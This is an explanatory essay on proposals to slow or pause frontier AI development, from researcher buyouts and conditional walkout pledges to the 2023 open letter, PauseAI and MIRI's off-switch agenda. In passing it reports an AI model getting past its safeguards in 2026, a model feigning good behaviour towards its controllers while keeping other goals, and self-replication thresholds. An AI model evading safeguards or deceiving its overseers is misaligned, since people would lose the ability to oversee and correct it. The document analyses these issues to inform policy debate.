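Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research and a donor pays 1,000 of them $2 million a year each to stop. All the numbers in this example are invented. Employers replace 70% of those who leave, so the field shrinks by 300 people, or 3%. Suppose also that progress varies with the square root of the number of researchers, because people in a larger field duplicate more of each other's work. The square root of 0.97 is about 0.985, so progress is about 1.5% slower. The donor therefore spends $2 billion a year and delays AI by about five and a half days for each year of payments.

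If employers couldn't replace anybody, progress would be about 5% slower, and the same money would buy 19 days of delay. The result changes more if some researchers matter much more than others. If the thousand who leave had been producing half of all progress, and their replacements made up 70% of the loss, progress would fall by 15%, a delay of about 55 days a year. So a buyout is a poor bargain if researchers are roughly interchangeable, but might be reasonable if a donor can identify the exceptional people and get them to accept. Those people are likely to be the most expensive and the most attached to their work.

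The example ignores how the payments would affect everyone else. If having worked on capabilities entitles people to $2 million a year for doing nothing, more students will want to work on capabilities. A donor could limit the offer to people who were in the field before a certain date, but their replacements would soon ask for the same deal. She could also promise never to repeat the offer, but that would work only if people believed her.

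The donor would also have to trust the researchers. Someone paid to stop working could still advise a start-up or send ideas to a friend, and a promise to keep quiet is even harder to check than a promise to stop work. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar people from working in their profession. Paying in monthly instalments would help, since the donor could stop when a researcher took a new job, but she would have to keep paying for as long as she wanted the delay to last.

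Employers would probably be angry. Losing key staff for three months could leave a company unable to fulfil its contracts, and most employees have no right to take that much time off. Supporters of the $1 million offer suggested having an eighth of the researchers take the time off at once, over two years, or making the arrangement with the companies. Colbourn would also have paid the employer, for example $5 million to Tao's university alongside $10 million to Tao. These ideas might work for a short course in alignment, but a company has much less reason to cooperate with a scheme meant to stop its research.

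Some people thought a fight with the companies might be useful, because a company that threatened staff for taking an interest in safety would draw attention to the issue. Others replied that safety advocates still had fairly good relations with the companies, which would be hard to repair after a fight. The second group has the better argument unless the buyout is much more effective than in the example, because the companies' cooperation matters more than a few days' delay.

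Individual researchers who stop working can be replaced, so a donor could instead try buying whole AI projects and closing them. The person who suggested this wondered whether it might take $1 trillion, and whether new organisations would immediately fill the gap. They probably would, since the former owners and investors would have a trillion dollars to spend.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

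The best precedent for researchers holding back together involved no payments. In the early 1970s Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he put the experiment off. Splicing DNA soon became easy enough for many laboratories. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

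Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines in 1976.

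The moratorium shows that leading scientists can stop promising work before anyone has been hurt, and that their colleagues may follow. Because the request went to everyone at once, a scientist who complied didn't expect to lose the discovery to a rival. But biologists gave up much less than AI researchers would have to. The moratorium covered a few kinds of experiment for less than a year, and biologists had plenty of other work.

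The biologists also mostly worked in universities and depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing her funding. The commercial biotechnology industry had barely begun. By contrast, a frontier AI developer would have to postpone research that is its main product and that investors have already paid for. The biologists could also describe a plausible way to resume their work, since they knew how to contain bacteria. Nobody has equally convincing precautions for AI systems more capable than people, so a similar moratorium on AI could last much longer.

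### A conditional pledge

A more recent example from biology inspired a proposal for AI in May 2026. Synthetic biologists had agreed to stop work towards mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* suggested that employees of frontier developers could make a similar agreement through a conditional pledge. Each would promise to stop capabilities work for a minimum number of months, but only if enough employees at each of the companies made the same promise.

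The proposal left both numbers open. Its provisional list of companies was OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety. The condition is meant to help people who are worried but think that leaving by themselves would achieve nothing. A researcher who signs risks little until many others are ready to act, and employers can't easily replace hundreds of people who stop at once.

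The organisers would begin with a survey on whether any version of the pledge was acceptable. If one was, they would set up a secure website where researchers signed with their real names and proved where they worked. The site would publish the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies, and would reveal the signatories only if the condition was met. The author had no complete solution for verifying somebody's job without any risk that the employer would find out.

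Signatories could still lose their jobs when the agreement took effect. A researcher on a US H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might also face government scrutiny. If the agreement requires enough signatures at every company, the staff of the least worried company can block it. Dropping that company would make the condition easier to meet, but its managers could then continue the work while their competitors stopped.

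The author argued that the pledge would help the case for government action even if nobody ever had to stop work. A large number of signatures would show that researchers were worried enough to risk their careers, while a small number would show that the industry couldn't be relied on to restrain itself. But politicians could just as easily take a short list as a sign that the people who know the technology best aren't very worried.

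The walkout was only a proposal, which the author couldn't lead and offered to anyone who could. A commenter estimated that the less trustworthy companies were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long pause would need their staff too. The commenter also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would do little. The author thought the companies still needed their researchers, but agreed that it might soon be too late for a walkout to have a major effect.

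## The case for building political will for a pause

If a researcher promises to stop working on AI, her employer can hire someone else, whereas a government can forbid anyone from doing the work. But officials need a reason to forbid it, and until about 2022 most people who worried about AI made little effort to give them one.

### Tools before awareness

In May 2011 Karnofsky was still trying to work out what the Singularity Institute was useful for, so he asked Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) is an edited transcript of their phone call and the emails that followed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky asked whether Tallinn would rather the institute raise awareness of the problem or develop tools to address it. Tallinn replied, "Clearly tools are more valuable than awareness." One tool he had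 in mind was a tripwire, a hidden mechanism that would shut down an AGI if it began to behave abnormally.

Tallinn also thought that the institute's most important contribution so far, by far, was pointing out the problem. He had first heard of it from the institute, and the AI developers he met often didn't know about it. So even by his account, awareness had apparently done more good than tools up to then. He probably meant that tools would matter more in the end, since he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10% and awareness can't shut down a machine. He was mainly thinking of awareness among developers, and neither man suggested asking governments to restrain AI research.

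Much of the exchange was about how developers would behave. Karnofsky expected the first AGI to work like Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but doesn't drive the car. He said nearly all software had worked this way, and people who built a very powerful version would be too cautious to let it rewrite itself or act freely. Tallinn replied that it would be trivial to add a small program to carry out the system's advice. He added that competing groups would be under enormous pressure to improve their systems and to cut the time spent waiting for a human.

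If Karnofsky was right, developers' ordinary caution would prevent most of the danger, and a campaign to influence them would add little. Companies have since built many systems that act by themselves, including the OpenAI model that got past its safeguards in September 2026, so Tallinn's prediction looks more accurate on this point. Tallinn concluded that the world needed more developers who understood safety. But if competition makes developers careless, one could also try to restrain the competition, which he didn't suggest.

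Tallinn had compared safety work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought there might be no bomb, or that it might look very different from what anyone expected. If it did, the actions people associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. This uncertainty is also a problem for political campaigns, because a law has to specify what it forbids.

### Grace's case for slowing AI

Opinion began to shift in late 2022. *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022) urged more alignment researchers to leave technical work for projects that might delay dangerous AI, such as outreach to AI researchers, demonstrations of alarming behaviour and safety standards for companies. Grace published her essay for AI Impacts about six weeks later, on December 22.

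Grace complained that people who feared AI had dismissed slowing it down almost without thought. They had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI. When this proved very hard, they still considered it unrealistic to ask people not to build the dangerous kind, because that would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thought they should judge both projects by the same standard of ambition. Many of her colleagues already tried not to speed AI up themselves, and some discussed coordinating a slowdown later, but she found hardly anyone considering how to slow it now. She wasn't certain that anyone should, but her tentative answer was yes.

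Grace blamed this partly on people associating slowing AI with terrorism or an implausibly perfect world agreement. Her list of eleven suggestions is much more mundane. Several are direct restrictions, such as persuading researchers and funders to stop, paying those who disagree, and getting companies to publish less. Others are political, including demonstrating risks, writing opinion pieces and science fiction, going on television, and pressing for rules on the production and sale of AI chips. Grace expected broad condemnation of AI progress to affect job choices, company policies, and national laws.

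To show that restraint is normal, she listed valuable technologies that societies have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have also all avoided genetically modifying babies, without any explicit agreement, although doing so might make those countries more competitive. When a scientist in China did it anyway, the authorities imprisoned him.

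These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable. They are less useful for estimating the chance of restraining AI, because Grace collected successes and didn't count failed attempts to slow a technology. Few of the restrained technologies had backers as rich as today's frontier AI developers. The strep vaccine is also an awkward precedent, because opponents of a pause fear a ban that lasts for decades while people die.

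### Whether rivals would have to race

The usual objection is that if one country slows down, a less careful one will win. It was among the objections the blogger Scott Alexander had collected, and Grace answered it with a simple game. Two sides each own ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes the other side's ten units, so each does better by building whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. The average results for one side are:

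| | Other side builds | Other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side holds back | −10 | 0 |

A side that builds alone gives up one unit and has equal chances of gaining or losing ten, so it loses one on average. Each side's best choice is now to copy the other. If the rival builds, a side loses six units by building and ten by holding back, but if the rival holds back, holding back is better.

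With these payoffs, racing is always best when the chance of disaster is below 45%, and never best when it is above 90%. The typical machine learning researcher in surveys Grace cites puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%, well below the lower threshold. But Grace made up the payoffs, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of building. If extinction counts as a loss of 1,000 units, the lower threshold falls to just under 1%. A government that accepted the researchers' estimate would then want to hold back as long as it was confident that its rival would too.

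The game therefore gives some support to international agreements, provided each side can check what the other is doing, and less support to stopping alone. A government that thinks the risk is negligible would also want to cheat, so the agreement would need penalties as well as inspections.

Grace added that countries aren't the only possible actors, and that people who say "we" can't slow down because of China tend to forget that they could talk to people in China. If the United States would accept limits but fears that China won't, China is in an excellent position to propose them. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred replied, and they seemed to her much like researchers in the United States.

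### What the essay changed

A later reviewer thought the essay had probably been very influential. Around the time it appeared, he and many others changed their strategies, and slowing AI became a much more common goal. His firsthand account is useful, but he doesn't claim to know how much of the change was due to Grace. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, and that alone must have persuaded many people that AI was moving fast.

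The reviewer was hesitant when he read an early draft, and thought later events partly justified his hesitation. He believed technological progress was the main reason for humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an unusually strong argument. The arguments that were catching on were mostly about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to traditional romance. Someone who accepts those as grounds for a halt should oppose much of technology. He still thought an alliance with people who held these views was probably worthwhile, but noticed how hard it was to work with allies without starting to repeat their beliefs.

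### From public concern to an enforceable halt

Convincing people that AI is dangerous isn't enough to produce a pause, because politicians can ignore an opinion that doesn't affect how anyone votes. Grace suspected that most people already saw AI as a problem, but not as the most pressing one. Her evidence was casual, and included conversations with taxi drivers, her therapist and a make-up artist who talked at length about the dangers of AI. Polls have since found a similar pattern, with people worried about AI but giving it low priority.

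A politician's decision to support a pause depends on its *salience*, the weight that voters give the issue when they choose a candidate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of voters favour a pause but only 0.5% would change their vote to get one, while 1% would change their vote to stop it because their jobs or savings depend on AI companies. A politician who supports the pause would then lose votes, even though most people want it. If campaigners raise the 0.5% to 3%, she would gain votes, even if total support for the pause hasn't changed. Campaigners may therefore achieve more by making a minority care a great deal than by persuading the remaining sceptics.

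Officials who want to act then need a measure they can adopt. Somebody has to decide which systems it covers, draft the law, and defend it against companies that say it will hand the lead to China. After it passes, inspectors must be able to find and stop anyone training a forbidden model. Other countries also need a way to check compliance, or a government willing to hold back may conclude that its rival is cheating.

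These steps can support one another. A believable inspection method makes it easier for officials to support a pause, and officials who take the danger seriously can make voters care about it more. But public concern can rise and fall faster than anyone can build an inspection system. Grace pointed to February 2020, when many people changed their minds about COVID-19 within weeks. If opinion on AI shifted as quickly, an unprepared government might pass a law it couldn't enforce.

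Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in reply to Orpheus16 and colleagues that he feared mass outreach would spread false beliefs that happened to favour a slowdown. He had asked at least 19 people for an argument for working on AI alignment, and only two gave one that he didn't consider clearly flawed. A common weakness was that people couldn't explain why a model that did what its users wanted would stop doing so when made larger. He guessed that about 50 people in the world could make a good case.

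False beliefs about AI can lead to the wrong laws. Shah gave the example of a public that thinks AI is dangerous because it is unreliable. Governments might then keep AI away from nuclear weapons, and everyone might stop worrying about general-purpose models because nobody uses them for anything critical.

Grace was less worried about regulators' ignorance. She argued that regulators who don't understand a technology slow broad areas of activity all the time, usually by accident. She is probably right about a general slowdown. But to run a pause that spares harmless AI and ends when some safety condition is met, officials would have to be able to tell harmless systems from dangerous ones and judge whether developers had met the condition.

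A reader who returned to Shah's comment in January 2024 suggested a message that requires little technical knowledge: companies are trying to build something smarter than people, experts disagree about whether this is safe, and an unnecessary delay is a much smaller mistake than human extinction. This message avoids most of the errors Shah worried about, but people still have to believe that extinction is a serious possibility. The reader reported that educated left-leaning people online mostly regarded the risk of extinction as hype from the technology industry.

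### The 2023 open letter

The first large public attempt came three months after Grace's essay. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated March 22, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly.

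Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Work on other AI could continue. The signatories also wanted permanent measures, including new regulators, public money for safety research, liability for harm, and tracking of the most capable systems and large pools of computing power.

By May 5 the letter had 27,565 signatures. The best-known signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Tallinn, who had ranked tools above awareness twelve years earlier, also signed. Soares and three DeepMind researchers signed as well, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind did not.

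No frontier developer paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk launched an AI company that year. The signatories had asked for a verifiable pause but hadn't explained in the letter how anyone would verify it. They also listed the loss of control over civilisation alongside propaganda and job losses, the mixture that bothered Grace's reviewer. A broad list of concerns attracts more signatures but makes it harder to know which problem a pause has to solve before it can end.

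The letter may have been more successful at making the subject respectable. In May the three chief executives who hadn't signed it signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the autumn Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests to estimate the probability of doomsday. Both might have happened without the letter, since GPT-4 was also alarming people at the time.

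Some people in AI safety now think the letter made later warnings less credible, because the six months passed without a disaster and the letter looked like a false alarm. The signatories hadn't predicted a disaster within six months, but people are likely to judge a campaign that names a short period by what happens in that period. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute backed a statement against superintelligence that had no time limit.

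### Asking for what one wants

People who worried about AI disagreed about whether to ask for a full stop or something more modest. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, and his co-author Gabe had talked about pauses with safety researchers, investors and politicians. According to Leahy and Gabe, too many of these people reasoned that stopping progress towards AGI would be wonderful but was infeasible. Because people who demand infeasible things lose credibility, they thought it better to support feasible measures in public and keep quiet about the rest.

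Leahy and Gabe call this lying, because it predictably leaves others with a false belief. They also think it is bad strategy. They had often been told that they were in the minority, and that most people in AI safety disagreed with immediately stopping all progress towards AGI. Every researcher who privately wanted a stop but publicly praised the companies' safety policies made this seem true. On this view, people who hold back because their opinion falls outside the acceptable range help keep that range narrow. If respected organisations and employees of the AI companies all spoke plainly, each would face some consequences at first, but the position would soon stop looking extreme.

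This argument is convincing for people who think AI development should stop. The number of such people is less clear. One critic replied that many of the researchers under attack believed measures short of a pause could reduce the risk to less than 10%. He thought strict company policies, required by a regulator, could bring it below 5%, partly because they would force a stop when one was needed. He also doubted that halting large training runs would be enough while chips and algorithms kept improving. Another researcher said he had never hidden his view that building AI later and more slowly would be safer, but he expected governments to need clearer evidence before accepting the drawbacks.

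Those people had a different opinion about what would work and weren't concealing a demand for a pause. Accusing them of lying made it harder to discuss the disagreement. The quarrel got worse when the campaign group Control AI hired a truck to drive around Parliament Square in London showing a video of Paul Christiano, a researcher whose ideas had shaped the companies' policies. The group was demanding candour from others, but its own website at first named nobody. It later named a director who also worked at Conjecture.

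### A pause button

PauseAI, an activist group that organises protests, wants a pause now, but it also has an argument for people who think that now is too early. Most experts seem to agree that a pause might be good if AI develops too fast, but no government has the means to order an effective one. PauseAI calls these means a "pause button" and wants governments to start building it, whether or not they intend to use it soon.

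The distinction matters politically because people can support building a pause button without agreeing on how dangerous current systems are. PauseAI's more specific proposals have been harder to accept. They include requiring government approval to train models above a certain size, such as one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and banning the publication of algorithms that improve performance. Critics point out that one person can train a model of that size, and that a publication ban would restrict free speech. PauseAI also proposed forbidding models likely to score above 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unless their safety is guaranteed. Many models have passed that score without causing a catastrophe.

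A defender answered that the thresholds were probably just out of date and that pausing too early is a tolerable mistake. That's reasonable if the danger is as great as PauseAI thinks. But if harmless models have already crossed a threshold, undecided officials may suspect that the group's other warnings are exaggerated too. PauseAI has also had trouble recruiting people who agree with it. One supporter admitted that protesting felt low-status compared with doing machine learning research or writing long policy reports, and suspected that others stayed away for the same reason.

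Another objection is that a ban would drive research into secret military programmes, where safety researchers couldn't follow it. A supporter of a pause replied that he would be delighted, because each advance in AI depends on earlier ones, and small teams that can't share results would progress much more slowly than thousands of researchers who publish. His argument is reasonable for underground groups, but a military programme with tens of billions of dollars wouldn't be a small team. A pause that covered only companies might therefore leave the work to the organisations that are hardest to inspect.

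### MIRI's turn to politics

In mid-2023, MIRI made its main aim an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better. It announced the change early the next year. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. The public's response had also pleasantly surprised MIRI. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-read page for a week.

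MIRI said its new strategy was very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knew of looked worse. It also thought preparation could be worthwhile even if officials weren't ready to act, because a serious accident might change their minds. One staff member dissented, arguing that MIRI was better at research than at politics and could do more by working out safety standards that regulators and companies might use. Outsiders also wondered whether people hired for their mathematical ability would be good at persuading governments.

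In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, with endorsements from people as different as the economist Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's effect, but reported that members of Congress had found it valuable.

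A critical reviewer found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier work. She objected that Yudkowsky had formed his views when he expected programmers to write AI by hand, and had hardly changed them now that companies train neural networks on human writing. A MIRI employee answered that the argument had always depended on how capable the system was and how hard it was to give it the right goals, not on how people built it. Even so, a campaign that tells the public everyone will die needs to explain why neural networks trained on human writing would kill everyone.

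### What a halt would require

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe how a halt might work. They accept that there isn't currently enough political will for one, so they ask governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments could then choose a halt later. It would cover both the development and use of dangerous systems, and might last for decades.

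The plan relies heavily on monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, so governments could try to find out who owns them and check what the owners are doing with them. They would also need to prevent the theft of *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model without having to train it. Algorithmic secrets would need protection too, since they might let a group build a powerful system with fewer chips than inspectors are looking for. Published discoveries could make a halt harder to enforce for the same reason, which is also the worry behind withholding research.

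Governments would also need an emergency plan for an AI system or project already out of control, and an international agreement with an organization to run it. Barnett and Scher don't claim to know how to do all this. Their agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how long chip controls would remain effective and what else governments could control. MIRI has since published a draft treaty, but no government has built the off switch.

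Barnett and Scher compare this plan with three alternatives: a US government project to build superintelligence before anyone else, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. They rate the off switch and halt as the only option with a low risk of losing control of AI. They also give it a low risk of war, but a medium risk of locking in a bad political order, since an authoritarian government might abuse the power to shut projects down. The ratings are their own judgements of how each plan would turn out. The ratings don't measure how likely governments are to achieve a halt, and Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation among its drawbacks.

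They hope to win support from people who don't expect AI to cause extinction. A defence official, for example, might want to know where AI chips are because she fears terrorists or a foreign weapons programme. Such support probably makes the first steps easier. But Barnett and Scher note that many of the same measures would help a government trying to win the AI race, which would also want to watch its rivals and guard its own models. The official could support building the off switch at every stage and still oppose using it on her own country's projects.

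## The case for working with AI companies instead of slowing them

Many people who feared advanced AI took jobs at AI companies, or stayed on good terms with people who worked there, instead of trying to hold research back or win a pause. They reasoned that somebody would build powerful AI whatever they did, so the outcome depended on how careful the builders were. A safety method does no good unless the company with the most capable model uses it, and the company is more likely to use one that its own staff developed. A careful company that leads the field can also spend more on safety and influence what governments require of everyone else. On this view, campaigning against the companies puts these benefits at risk for a delay that may never come.

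### The fossil fuel community

Scott Alexander discussed this position in August 2022 in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The audio version, Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Machine Alignment Monday 8/8/22* (2022), opens with an imaginary world in which oil companies and environmental activists belong to one "fossil fuel community". In that world, people from Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety worked like this, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies advancing AI capabilities.

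This is odd if the best hope is to delay superhuman AI until someone knows how to control it. Alexander first made the case for being less friendly. People could show mild disapproval when a friend goes into capabilities research, or they could press for regulation. Even clumsy rules might help, because Europe's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He ruled out violence and lawbreaking, which he considered the quickest way to lose all support.

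AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* suggests that AI safety and capabilities researchers are friendly because they mostly want the same thing, a technological utopia built with the help of AGI, though they disagree about how hard it will be to make the AGI safe. The essay compares safety researchers to environmentalists who want cleaner coal and pipelines that leak less. It would be unsurprising for a pipeline safety expert to later found a fracking company. Most environmentalists, however, want to replace fossil fuels. The essay calls for more people to take the equivalent view of AI and work directly on disease or energy, without assuming that AGI has to come first.

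Alexander went on to give reasons against slowing AI, and some readers thought he opposed it. In September 2022 he wrote that he had meant to survey other people's opinions. The following March, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, he asked people to stop citing him as an authority against a slowdown, adding, "I'm not against it". He had wanted advocates to go beyond essays that called for slowing AI without giving specifics.

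### Slowing the wrong people

One reason was the familiar worry about losing to someone less careful. Safety advocates have the most influence in the United States, especially over the companies that care most about safety, so those are the companies they would slow down. Human survival might then depend on the competence of a more reckless builder, and if people did survive, that builder's values would shape the future.

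Grace's simple game, described in the previous section, suggests that racing makes little sense if the race is likely to kill everyone. But many people would race despite a small risk of disaster, because they think the other side would make worse use of a victory. Grace built a more complicated model for AI Impacts to test this. In it, each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and some of its safety work also helps the other side.

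In one of her examples, putting everything into safety is the best choice in the model, even though the conditions seem to favor racing. An AGI that nobody has aligned has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The opponent does no safety work and is more likely to misuse a victory. Racing gives a 50% chance of winning with an unsafe system. Putting everything into safety reduces the chance of winning to zero, but half of the safety work carries over to the opponent, who then wins with a much safer system.

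The result depends on the opponent using the work. A rival company might ignore it or be unable to apply it to a different kind of AI model. Grace doesn't think the models are very good, and claims only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower. That seems right, and it weakens the case for racing more than it supports a slowdown.

Alexander later became less worried about the race with China, at least when it came to safety rules. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the United States had about ten times as much computing power as China, and that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training. If so, a careful company can do a good deal of testing without losing the lead, but pausing for a year would set it back a year.

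A worldwide agreement would remove the disadvantage to careful companies, but another objection was that coordinating the whole world is extremely difficult. Grace replied that people often coordinate without an agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would be strange. If building a certain kind of AI is bad for whoever builds it, good information might be enough to stop most people, and stigma or similar laws in different countries could deter some of the others. But only some AI companies expect their product to be dangerous, and they all expect to profit from it, which gives them a strong incentive to disbelieve information about the danger.

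### Friends in the industry

Some people also regarded calls for a slowdown as "defecting" against capabilities researchers. In game theory, to defect is to stop cooperating. Safety advocates valued their friendships with these researchers for their own sake, and because friends inside the companies might make sure safety was taken seriously. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes expected a campaign for regulation to fail, since voters and politicians like jobs and cures for diseases. He thought it would also make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

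Grace objected to the word "defection". She argued that capabilities researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them to be careful is cooperative. She saw little cooperation in safety advocates keeping quiet while the other side builds dangerous machines anyway. Advocates may have good reason to fear that companies will punish them, but she thought they should describe the problem as fear of punishment, because "defection" makes them sound dishonourable. Many people outside the AI safety community have no such friendships to lose, so they could campaign for a slowdown even if its members couldn't.

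Her first two points are mostly about morality, but Byrnes's worry was practical. A company that feels attacked may stop sharing its models or listening to safety researchers, whether or not it has a right to. Her point about outsiders answers this worry better, although companies might not distinguish between the outsiders who run a campaign and the safety researchers who agree with it.

Staying on friendly terms with AI companies also has drawbacks. *What just happened?*, a retrospective on AI safety, describes a community that rarely criticised AGI companies until recently and was unwilling to challenge powerful institutions. Some people also doubt that a careful company can help much with policy, because it needs investors and talented staff, who are hard to attract if it calls too loudly for a slowdown. It therefore tends to oppose a slowdown that its safety-minded founders might otherwise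 have supported, and it gives its rivals another competitor to race against.

### How a pause might backfire

In a 2023 debate organised by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely even if governments adopted one. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help.

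Belrose thought a pause would make alignment research worse. Researchers improve a system by watching it misbehave, changing something and trying again. A ban on models stronger than GPT-4 would limit researchers to models she thought developers could already align pretty well. She pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. Much of the theory from that period turned out to be of little use, including MIRI's, as MIRI admitted.

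She also expected AI to improve more abruptly after a pause, because chips would keep getting better in the meantime (a compute overhang). Researchers could then face a much more capable system with little time to correct its faults. She thought nearly all the danger came from sudden jumps like this.

She also argued that a pause would move research to worse places. She didn't expect every government to join, so illegal labs in countries with a pause could rent computers in countries without one. The researchers who cared least about safety would leave for foreign companies or work for them remotely. Other governments would encourage the work because they would see a chance to catch up.

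The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers in a pause would still have GPT-4. It is far more capable than anything they had then, and they were far from understanding how it worked. But they couldn't study behaviour that appears only in stronger models. For example, a lab restricted to GPT-4 might never have seen anything like what happened in September 2026, when an OpenAI model got past its safeguards.

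That incident also counts against Belrose's optimism about alignment. She argued that AI should be easier to control than a person or an animal because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, since the plan wouldn't help a model earn good ratings. Her critics answered that a model might learn to be nice to the people who control it while keeping other goals, so good behaviour in training is weak evidence that the model is aligned.

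A worldwide pause would avoid most of the migration she feared, but she opposed that too, because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent global tyranny. Alexander considered this worry silly. International treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or because they don't work, and he doubted that voters would tolerate a ban that interfered with their laptops. His argument makes tyranny seem less likely, but it also gives reason to doubt that a pause would last.

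### Looking safe

An anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued in the same debate that if campaigners got the public to demand a pause, companies would put their effort into safety work that looks good to the public. The best alignment research would suffer because it is technical and hard to explain. In the worst case, compliance and publicity departments would replace safety teams.

Politicians could make the same mistake, as governments did when they banned plastic straws to help the environment. The researcher imagined a public campaign against reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Regulators might make the method so burdensome that companies switched to self-improving AI systems, which the researcher thought would be much worse.

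The researcher still wanted companies to stop in some circumstances. For instance, once a model completed 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, a regulator could require the developer to halt until it showed that continuing was safe. Advocates could pursue this by talking to companies and officials, and the researcher thought such conversations were already working. Britain had set up a task force on frontier AI, and many AI leaders had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. The researcher tentatively thought that a complete and lasting worldwide ban might be the best outcome, but didn't consider it realistic.

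The researcher admitted that public pressure has the huge advantage of getting more done. The choice is then between a lot of safety work of doubtful quality and less work that experts choose. But companies already want to look safe to customers, journalists and investors, even without a campaign. Informed critics can make it harder to fake safety by pointing out which measures are only for show. If everyone who could judge the measures avoids criticising the companies, the public has no way to tell which measures those are.

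### What delay costs

Delaying advanced AI could also leave people exposed for longer to other dangers it might protect them from, such as engineered diseases. Safety advocates can easily overlook this risk. In 2015 GiveWell's *Differential technological development* presented a simple model of the trade-off, using a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk at Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI.

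That leaves 14 points for everything else. The model spreads them evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, or about 0.165 points a year. It also assumes that safe advanced AI would make the remaining risk from other causes negligible. If AI arrives five years sooner, people therefore avoid five years of that risk, or 0.82 points.

Hurrying leaves less time to prepare, which might make the AI itself more dangerous. To cancel the reduction in overall extinction risk, the risk from AI would have to rise by the same 0.82 percentage points, from 5% to 5.82%, a relative increase of about 16%.

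The model doesn't include an estimate of how much the risk would rise. In GiveWell's example, 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5% to 2.5%, so each year would remove 0.125 percentage points on average. Five years would remove 0.625 points, less than the 0.82 points from other dangers, so faster AI would be slightly safer.

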